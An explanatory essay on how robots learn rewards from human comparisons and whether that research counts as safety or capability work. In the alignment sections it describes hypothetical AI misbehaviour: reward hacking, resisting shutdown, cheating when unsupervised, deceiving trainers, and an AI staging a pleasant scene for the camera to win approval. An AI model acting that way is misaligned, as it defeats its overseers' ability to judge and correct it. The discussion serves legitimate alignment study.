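# Learning from human preferences in robotics: safety research or capability research?

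## How a robot learns from human comparisons

Preference-based learning trains a machine from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It is a branch of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In ordinary RL, an engineer writes the rule that assigns the reward. In preference-based learning, a person watches pairs of short recordings and picks the better one in each pair, and a second program works out a reward that would explain those choices.

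Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), using it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. They presented it both as a step towards safe AI and as a way to widen what RL can do, and people still disagree about whether such research is mainly safety or capability research. Much of that disagreement rests on how the method works and what the first experiments measured.

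### Why a reward for "clean the table" is hard to write

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a wheeled robot with two arms to sweep rubbish off a table into a bag held in its left gripper. At every step, the robot's software takes in an observation (a depth-camera image reduced to 50 points, plus seven numbers for the state of the robot's body) and puts out an action. The action is a list of 17 numbers: three for the speed of the base, two for the joints of the head camera and six for the movement of each hand. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and training changes it. Because all 17 numbers vary smoothly, unlike the handful of joystick moves in an Atari game, this is a continuous control problem. Steering a car and setting the torque in a knee joint are other examples.

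A policy that runs for a while produces a trajectory, that is, a sequence of observations and actions. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, RL looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where the average runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. Everything the engineer wants has to enter through $r_t$.

The reward that Hu and colleagues wrote for the sweeping task has five terms. They reward the robot for pointing the camera at the rubbish, pushing the rubbish off the table, moving the base towards the rubbish and keeping the bag close to it, and they penalize collisions and large contact forces. The robot earns its reward when rubbish leaves the table while the bag is near, which should be nearly equivalent to getting rubbish into the bag, though no term measures that directly. The terms for looking and approaching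 are there only to guide the robot towards that event, a technique known as reward shaping. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of this technique in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that the learner collects reward for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value of its own.

Sometimes a robot's sensors cannot measure what matters. In *Robotic Table Wiping via Reinforcement Learning and Whole-body Trajectory Optimization*, Lew, Singh and colleagues (2022) wanted a robot to wipe up spills. The natural reward is the amount of liquid on the wiper, but the robot cannot observe that, so they based the reward on how the dirty pixels in a camera image change. They also added a fixed penalty for letting dirt leave the table. Without it, pushing a spill over the edge would have scored as well as wiping it up.

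More complex tasks have more requirements. For setting a table, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, which includes not pointing a knife at them. Christiano and colleagues used the example of cleaning a table. They noted that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and that a simple function that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy people. A reward that differs from what its designers want is called misspecified, and scoring well on it in a way they did not want is called reward hacking.

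### Comparisons and other kinds of human feedback

A person can usually recognise a clean table even if they can't write a rule that defines one. Robotics researchers have several ways to use that judgement, and each requires the person to do something different.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | At the table |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two recorded behaviours | "The left clip is better" |
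| Rating | Scores one behaviour on a scale | "That sweep was a 6 out of 10" |
| Success label | Marks whether an attempt achieved the task | "Table clear: yes" |
| Correction | Takes over control to fix a mistake | Steers the arm around a cup |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the robot through it, for the robot to imitate | Clears the table by remote control |

People only need to watch clips to give comparisons or ratings, and they find comparisons easier to give consistently. A rater who scores a single clip needs some standard to score it against, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that in a comparison the other clip serves as that standard. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially on robot tasks. Comparisons had an advantage even without human inconsistency. When the learner received each clip's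 exact total reward instead of a comparison, it did much worse on continuous control, probably because reward totals there vary so widely in size that a network has trouble predicting them.

Comparisons give a robot little information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that someone comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. The roboticist Erdem Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that the feedback that is easiest for a person to give also carries the least information per answer, so a robot may need many more rounds of it than it would need demonstrations. A demonstration contains the whole movement, but somebody has to be able to perform it, and a robot that only imitates cannot go far beyond its teacher.

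A single overall verdict can also be ambiguous. Torne and colleagues argue that if one attempt is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which a rater should prefer, and that two clips from different stages of a long task may hardly be comparable. Success labels avoid this in principle, because one yes or no can cover every criterion, but the learner must then discover which part of a long attempt made the difference.

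The kinds of feedback in the table overlap, because some can be turned into comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, converted corrections by treating the corrected stretch as preferable to the original, and demonstrations by treating them as preferable to random behaviour. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) builds comparisons from human interventions. In the simulated robot and driving tasks of Metz and colleagues, some kinds of feedback matched an expert policy in three of ten environments, but results in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, fell well short of training on the true reward. A program generated all of that feedback from a known reward, so the tests don't show which kind suits people best. Robots can also learn from people without comparisons. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used only demonstrations, success labels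 and corrections to train a large robot model to fold laundry and make espresso.

### The training loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues maintains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, a learned function $\hat r(o,a)$ that scores behaviour and stands in for a written reward. Three processes run side by side and feed one another:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts it to raise the total of $\hat r$.
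2. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of those trajectories and shows them to a person. The person answers that the left or the right clip is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. Supervised learning, the ordinary fitting of a function to labelled examples, adjusts $\hat r$ to match the answers so far.

The RL algorithm then trains the policy on the updated $\hat r$, and people compare clips of the new behaviour. These comparisons have to continue as the policy improves, because a reward model fitted only to early behaviour can be badly wrong about later behaviour.

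The reward model makes the method practical. RL on tasks like these takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to reward the robot's behaviour throughout. The reward model can score every step, while the person sees only a sample of the behaviour, about 0.1% according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

On the robot tasks, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot), and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result, while longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which answering time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.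 Raters made a quarter of the comparisons at the start, on clips from a policy that still moved at random, and were asked questions less often as training went on.

The software was also designed to choose useful pairs for the person to compare. It trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues, who included three of the same researchers, went back to random choice.

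### From answers to rewards: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting $\hat r$ takes a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and choices, which the software records. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let $R_1$ be the sum of $\hat r$ over all the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for clip 2. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 as

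$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal and approaches 100% as clip 1's sum rises further above clip 2's. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the robot sweeps most of the crumbs into the bag in clip 1 but only pushes them around in clip 2, and the current reward model gives the clips total rewards of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%.

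Training then compares such predictions with the answers. For each pair, write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the shares of the person's vote: 1 and 0 if clip 1 won, 0 and 1 if clip 2 won, one half each for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out. The loss, which the fitting procedure makes as small as it can, is

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\Big].$$

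If the person chooses clip 1, this pair adds $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13, to the loss and changes the reward model only slightly. If the person chooses clip 2, the pair adds $-\log 0.12$, or about 2.13, and fitting pushes the total for clip 1 down and the total for clip 2 up. This push is more than seven times as strong as the opposite push when the person chooses clip 1. A tie pulls the two totals together. After several hundred answers, the steps that tend to appear in the chosen clips have high rewards, although nobody scored the steps themselves.

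People also press the wrong key. In the plain formula, the probability of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the gap grows, so one slip on an obvious pair can distort the fit. With a gap of 10, the slip produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, which is 84%. This assumption caps every prediction at 95% and reduces the loss from the slip to about 3.

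Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total for a clip of $k$ steps by $kc$, so both totals rise by the same amount and their difference does not change. With 30-step clips and $c = 5$, the totals of 3 and 1 become 153 and 151, and the prediction is still 88%. (With clips of 30 and 40 steps, the constant would not cancel, because one total would rise by 150 and the other by 200.) Doubling every reward changes the prediction in the example from 88% to 98% but keeps the behaviours in the same order. The researchers rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the RL algorithm.

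The missing zero point would matter if the robot could end an episode early by falling over, because each extra step it stayed upright would raise or lower its total reward by $c$. Christiano and colleagues had removed such early endings because stopping an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the goal, and they wanted the goal to come from the feedback.

Bıyık also mentions other models of how reward relates to choice, such as Thurstone's, which adds bell-curve noise to the value of each option, and models from behavioural economics that allow for known human biases. Bradley–Terry is still in everyday use. In 2026, Torne and colleagues used the same formula and loss to fit reward models for a real robot arm, but their raters compared attempts separately on qualities they named themselves, such as speed or carefulness.

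### What the simulated robots learned

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot, the Ant, walk. Each task comes with a written reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and later used to measure its performance. For most tasks, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were given a sentence or two of instructions and general advice to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For comparison, the researchers also ran the method with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward.

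With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary RL on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less steady. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. These results are good, but the evidence is thin because each human-feedback curve is a single run, while every other curve averages five, and one of the researchers rated two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, for lack of time. The broad finding that a few hundred answers suffice is fairly safe, since it holds across all eight tasks and the synthetic labels support it, but small gaps between human and synthetic labels on any one task mean little.

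The researchers also edited the "true" reward. They removed the original tasks' penalty on large joint torques because torque does not show in a video. This made the test fair, but it points to a limit of the method, because the reward model cannot learn from a rater what the rater cannot see. On a real robot, the same would apply to contact force, which Hu and colleagues included in their written reward for cleaning the table.

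With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than RL on the true reward, which is surprising because the labels were based only on that reward. The likely explanation, which the researchers offer only as a possibility, is that the learned reward comes earlier. A robot that shifts its weight before a stride has earned no true reward yet, but clips that show the shift often show the stride as well, so the reward model learns to assign reward to both. The policy is then rewarded as soon as the robot shifts its weight, and it learns faster.

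The Ant task gave a similar result with human raters, whose answers beat the synthetic labels by a clear margin. The instructions explain much of this. They told contractors to prefer the robot that was standing upright, then the one whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was added to other terms and proved less useful. It makes sense for a robot to learn to stand before it learns to run, and the raters' answers imposed that order. Part of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. A program that followed the same rule might have done as well as the people, but nobody tested one. The result does show that feedback meant to convey a goal can also act as reward shaping, and make a robot better at a task for which engineers had already written a reward.

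The more striking demonstrations involved tasks with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Another simulated robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. The backflip also took some 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a formula that multiplies backward rotation by a factor made up of height, joint effort and backward drift. It worked, but they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant. This comparison covers only one skill, with ratings from the people who designed the method and results judged by eye from videos, so it cannot show how the two approaches compare in general.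 It does show that a person who can recognise a backflip can teach one without working out a reward formula.

The Atari results were more mixed. Raters gave 5,500 answers per game, and the method learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but Leike and colleagues reported that it failed outright on a couple, including Qbert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They reasoned that once labour costs about as much as computing, there is little to gain from asking fewer questions.

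### Before and after 2017

Most parts of the method predate Christiano and colleagues' work. In TAMER, from 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people reward a learning agent directly. Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from preferences to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, one led by Riad Akrour and the other by Weiwei Cheng. In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz, Cheng and others gave it a formal framework, and Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed asking people to compare short clips, though a program gave the answers in their experiments. Akrour's group had already learned a reward from comparisons and then optimised it, on problems with four degrees of freedom and hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues moved to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and used neural networks to find the features. Because they asked about clips rather than whole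 trajectories, they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort.

Some later methods drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization, which became popular for language models, starts from the problem of raising reward without straying far from an existing policy. The best policy for that problem has an exact formula in terms of the reward, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. With that expression in the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the model to people's answers trains the policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from a criticism of the original model, that people seem to judge a clip less by the reward it collects than by how far each action falls short of the best one available. For example, a robot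 heading efficiently towards the crumbs has collected no reward yet, but it has made no mistakes. The method replaces the summed reward with the log-probability that the policy gives to the actions in the clip, and trains the policy by supervised learning.

Learning a policy directly from comparisons appeals to roboticists because it removes the RL stage, which is resource-intensive and often unstable. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a direct method, and *RoDiF* (2026) uses comparisons to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by refining random noise step by step. However, direct methods also remove the separate reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues list among its benefits that researchers can test it on its own before any policy trains on it, and that it can score new behaviour that no person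 has labelled.

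## The case that feedback research is safety research

A separate reward model also appeals to people who worry about what a machine is trying to achieve. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divide the work so that the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. Anyone who understands the reward model then knows what training pushes the policy towards, and can compare it with what people want. Getting the two to match is part of alignment, the problem of building machines that act as their users intend.

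Christiano and colleagues had both this motive and a more practical one for their 2017 experiments. On the first page of their paper, they start with the practical motive. They write that RL had succeeded where the reward was well specified, but that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that overcoming this would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". A paragraph later they trace recent worries about misalignment between human values and the objectives of RL systems to the same difficulty, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a 2016 list of safety problems that two of the team had helped to write. Because the researchers gave both motives and tied them to the same obstacle, their stated motives can't settle whether this was safety research or capability research.

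The safety case needs an argument about machines and people, and its strongest form has four premises:

1. A capable optimiser pursues the reward that its designers give it.
2. For many tasks, nobody can write the right reward.
3. People can recognise good behaviour that they can neither specify nor demonstrate.
4. Later schemes for overseeing stronger AI need the same machinery for learning from costly human judgement.

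If machines pursue written rewards that are wrong, and people can tell good behaviour from bad, then learning the reward from people removes one source of danger. For the work to matter beyond the tasks people can judge today, people would have to be able to tell good behaviour from bad on those other tasks too.

### Do optimisers pursue their rewards?

A stronger learner finds more ways to raise its total reward, including ones nobody intended. Leike and colleagues point out that designers want some of this inventiveness. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favour with Move 37, which no human would have recommended. The same kind of search can also find and exploit a bug in a simulator.

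However, a trained policy may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between that reward and the one the agent seems to be maximising, judging by its behaviour. The agent may have explored too little, or conditions may have changed since training. For example, a robot might be trained to sweep crumbs into a bag in a laboratory where the bag always hangs on the left. It may learn only to sweep left, even though the reward was correct.

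For this reason, alignment researchers often describe the task as two steps, which Christiano explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The first, outer alignment, is to find an objective that captures what people want well enough. The second, inner alignment, is to build a system that has taken on that objective. Human feedback mostly helps with the first. Rewards still need to be written well, because training favours whatever scores well, but a good reward model leaves part of the problem unsolved.

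How much of the safety problem a good reward leaves unsolved depends on the stakes. Christiano told Filan that a good reward is enough if no single decision can do much harm, because developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes. A robot sweeping a table roughly meets that condition, but a car at motorway speed can kill someone with one bad decision, so it has to learn about fatal situations without entering them.

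### Can nobody write the right reward?

In principle, a right reward always exists if good behaviour is possible. Leike and colleagues give a short proof. Let $H$ be the set of all histories, meaning complete records of what the agent did and observed, in which it behaves as intended. Then pay it every few steps according to

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

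Any policy that is optimal for this reward behaves well. But nobody can write out $H$, which has to exclude, among other things, resisting shutdown, causing irreversible side effects and cheating when no supervisor is watching. Leike and colleagues hope to learn it from examples, as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. They present this as an assumption and warn that success is not guaranteed.

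Robotics engineers could fairly reply that they often write adequate rewards, as researchers did for the table-sweeping robot and even for the backflip. For a narrow task in a controlled room, a written reward and careful testing may well be enough. The premise is more convincing for broad tasks. Leike and colleagues mention some things that make a task harder: the details of the user's wishes that matter, the range of things the machine can do, and the opportunities for an unacceptable outcome. Cleaning a room, for example, offers more opportunities for an unacceptable outcome than choosing music does.

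The premise also supports the rival view. A missing reward can stop a robot from learning a task at all, and Leike and colleagues open their abstract by calling it an obstacle to applying RL in the real world. A company that wants to sell a laundry-folding robot has a reason to remove that obstacle, whatever it thinks about safety. Leike and colleagues treat this overlap as an advantage, because a safety method has to be useful for people to adopt it. They want aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has an incentive to build unaligned ones.

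### Can people recognise what they cannot specify or demonstrate?

Robots provide the clearest cases of behaviour that people can judge but struggle to demonstrate. Nobody can use their own body to show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, and Christiano and colleagues note that demonstration is difficult for any machine with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. People can still say which of two attempts looked better. Christiano told Filan that learning from such judgements is "the most basic thing you can do", because the method's one assumption about the person is so easy to see.

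Leike and colleagues use an analogy from computer science to support the wider claim that many tasks are easier to judge than to do. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy makes judging robots look easier than it is, because someone checking a route can see all of it, while someone comparing robot clips cannot see joint torque or contact force. Leike and colleagues accept that unaided people cannot judge some work at all, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

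It is easier to tell whether a robot loaded a dishwasher well by checking the dishes after the wash than by watching a clip of the loading. But Christiano told Filan that judging over longer periods also gives a system more room to manipulate whatever the person looks at. In his extreme example, an AI builds a pleasant little village in front of the camera while the rest of the world goes badly. Training a system on human approval encourages this whenever good appearances are easier to produce than good results.

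Sweeping, folding and walking are mostly tasks that a person can judge. Experiments with robots can therefore show that learning from human judgement works, but they are of little use for studying what happens when that judgement fails.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Some roboticists make the safety case differently, by proposing a robot that never treats its reward as settled. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now better known as the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward, so the robot has to treat the person's behaviour as evidence about it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences.

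Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept being stopped, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed in a model they called the off-switch game. Let $u$ be the value to the person of something the robot is about to do, and let switching off be worth 0. If the robot goes ahead, it expects $\mathbb{E}[u]$. If it waits for a person who knows $u$ and will stop it whenever $u$ is negative, it expects $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$, and

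$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0).$$

Suppose the table-cleaning robot finds a scrap of paper among the crumbs. It estimates an 80% chance that the paper is rubbish, in which case sweeping it up is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is somebody's note, in which case sweeping it up is worth −3. Sweeping it up immediately is worth $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ on average. Waiting for a person to check is worth 0.8, because the person stops the robot if the paper is a note. The robot would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain the paper was rubbish, or if the delay reduced the value by more than 0.6. Waiting would also be worth less if the person often made mistakes.

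Dorsa Sadigh, Dragan and others combined this approach with comparisons in 2017. Their software kept a probability distribution over the rewards a driver might have in mind for a simulated car, and chose the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most possibilities. The method of Christiano and colleagues makes less use of uncertainty, because it uses disagreement among its reward models only to choose clips and trains the policy on the models' average as if that were the true reward. This training gives the robot no reason to stop and ask, so the off-switch result does not apply to preference-based learning as researchers usually practise it.

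In an assistance game, the robot may have to infer a reward from what people do. Christiano told Filan that the hardest part of this inference is separating what people value from their mistakes and limitations, because no data cleanly distinguishes them. Someone who always leaves crumbs under the toaster may not mind them, or may never have noticed them. A robot needs some assumption about human error to tell which is true, and Christiano did not think researchers had good ones.

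### Does later oversight need the same machinery?

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work people cannot judge alone. Developers first train an assistant with ordinary human feedback on a task people can judge. That assistant then helps a person evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train a system that writes novels, for example, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Each stage still needs a reward model that learns from a limited number of expensive judgements.

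The history of this training method supports the claim that it transfers. Christiano tried it on language models in mid-2017, but the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019, and later work brought the method close to production. By the end of 2022 it was part of ChatGPT's training. The training loop had barely changed, except that people compared pieces of text instead of video clips. Members of the team also began testing simple tasks in which people needed AI help to judge the result, the step that recursive schemes depend on.

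This is good evidence for the value of the 2017 demonstration, but weaker evidence for the value of robotics itself. Christiano already thought that language models were the most important place to study human feedback. The simulated robots and Atari games showed that the method needed only a practical amount of human feedback, and further work on robot arms could not make the same contribution.

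A harder objection is that the effects of training may not carry over to situations it did not cover. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" because smarter machines encounter situations increasingly unlike their training.

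The experimental record is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured those ten failures, and Chen and colleagues distinguish them from tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,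 posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

Poor generalisation would be especially damaging in a recursive scheme, because each assistant has to help judge work unlike anything that people could check themselves. If five assistants in a chain each passed on a sound judgement 95% of the time, and nothing corrected their errors, the whole chain would be sound only about 77% of the time. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would build up like this or whether developers could dampen them. Later oversight schemes do need the machinery, but nobody has yet shown that it can generalise in the way they require.

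### Christiano's own justification

In January 2023, Christiano defended the work he had done on human feedback between 2017 and 2020. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate a model's actions by their expected consequences and train it to produce the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. Before 2017, though, most machine learning researchers he talked to objected that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. They had little interest in the deeper problems of a method they did not expect to work.

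A working version changed that, and Christiano thinks basic solutions generally have to come first. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and researchers learn more about its failures by building it than by arguing. He also points out that later schemes reuse the method, and that researchers gain experience in turning alignment ideas into working systems, which would be useful even if future proposals looked very different.

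He concedes that most of these benefits would disappear if training on human evaluations were bound to fail, since this work is a first step in that approach. But he does not think anyone has shown that it is bound to fail. He thinks the standard arguments that it will fail mostly concern systems beyond human level, and that whether AI would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures is an open empirical question. Critics also say that the work hastened the deployment of AI, a harm he considers small.

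Christiano wants each project on human feedback to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, since he does not count every advance in human feedback as an advance in alignment. His examples include rare but very harmful failures that developers cannot train on directly, questions whose answers human overseers cannot easily check, and models that seem to have learned what people want but do something else.

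By that standard, a method that teaches a robot arm to fold shirts from half as many comparisons is not safety research merely because people supply the comparisons. A study of whether a car's learned reward still ranks manoeuvres correctly in dangerous situations missing from its training data has a much better claim to being safety research. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that learning from less data was valuable on tasks where people can tell good behaviour from bad, but he was less worried about failing to solve that problem because he expected it to get easier as AI improved.

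## The case that feedback research mainly speeds up deployment

A robot arm that learns to fold shirts from half as many comparisons costs less to train, so a company can sell it sooner. The opposing argument is that companies hold back machines that don't do what customers want, and learning from human judgement removes that obstacle. If the worst dangers come from capable machines spreading faster than laws and institutions can adapt, removing the obstacle brings those dangers nearer, and more so the better the method works. Companies also profit from the work and will pay for it themselves, so a researcher who cares about safety could do more good elsewhere.

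### Critch's scores

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued along these lines. He scored ten research areas for how much they help existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Five of the ten areas show the pattern:

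| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch expects companies to use preference learning mostly to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. He accepts that preference learning helps with alignment, but he thinks progress in alignment is generally unhelpful to existential safety because it hastens the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing them.

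Most alignment research concerns one person and one machine, while Critch expects more trouble from many machines acting for many people and firms. If every household on a street wants its delivery robot to get through first, better preference learning would make each robot more faithful to its owner but would not settle which robot gives way. Critch would rather design machines from the start to fit into a society, with behaviour that outsiders can inspect and recognise as fair.

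Christiano replied under the post that alignment research reduces risk directly, because developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to build ones that pursue things nobody wants. He could not tell which step of this argument Critch rejected, and suspected that they mainly disagreed about how large the various risks are. That seems right, because the 1/10 score depends on an estimate of relative risk that Critch states but does not derive. A reader who worries more about single misaligned systems has little reason to accept the score.

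The 6/10 for human-robot interaction looks odd beside it, since teaching a robot arm through comparisons belongs to both areas. Critch's reasons explain the gap. People who work with robots have to think about the wishes and vulnerabilities of real people. They also deal with movements too complex for the people involved to model consciously, which he thinks resembles humanity's position towards future AI. These reasons mostly concern what researchers learn and pay attention to. A study of what forty people misunderstand about an arm as they teach it could earn that credit, but one in which a program generates all the comparisons, like that of Metz and colleagues, could not. Critch also warns that some research on human-robot interaction aims at deceiving people.

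His forecast about neglect has held up fairly well, at least at the large AI companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers (39%). They think its main commercial attraction is that models trained this way are much more helpful to users. However, the category also includes speculative schemes for supervising AI that people cannot judge unaided, and they expect companies to prefer techniques that are ready to use. Ordinary feedback methods can therefore attract many researchers while the harder work that Christiano cares about still has too few.

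### Capability externalities and safetywashing

Work to improve a safety measure may also make a system more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this side effect a capabilities externality and gives learning from users' preferences as an example. When people choose the better summary or piece of code, training on their choices makes a model better at summarising and coding, because "users prefer smarter models". Similarly, when people compare clips of a robot sweeping, they prefer the one in which the crumbs reach the bag, so their choices teach the robot to sweep.

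Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call capabilities bad. A more capable machine may avoid accidents, but it may also do more damage. They advise learning lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks, and in a related blog post Hendrycks and a co-author argue that such values stay relevant when circumstances change drastically. Robot tasks involve both. The qualities that Torne and colleagues listed for setting a table include speed, which is a preference about the task, and not pointing a knife at anyone, which is closer to a lasting value.

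They also propose a test in which researchers measure a method's effects on a safety goal and on general capabilities, then show that the balance has shifted towards safety. One of their examples of a capability measure is reward in Atari games, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to show that their method worked. By this standard, the 2017 experiments showed capability gains but included no separate measure of safety. The test would also have missed the main externality, the ability to train behaviour such as the backflip, for which no standard score existed.

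Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that researchers need basic working systems before they can study deeper problems, a defence close to the one Christiano would give the following January. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require advances in capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave such advances to the rest of the field and use them once they arrive.

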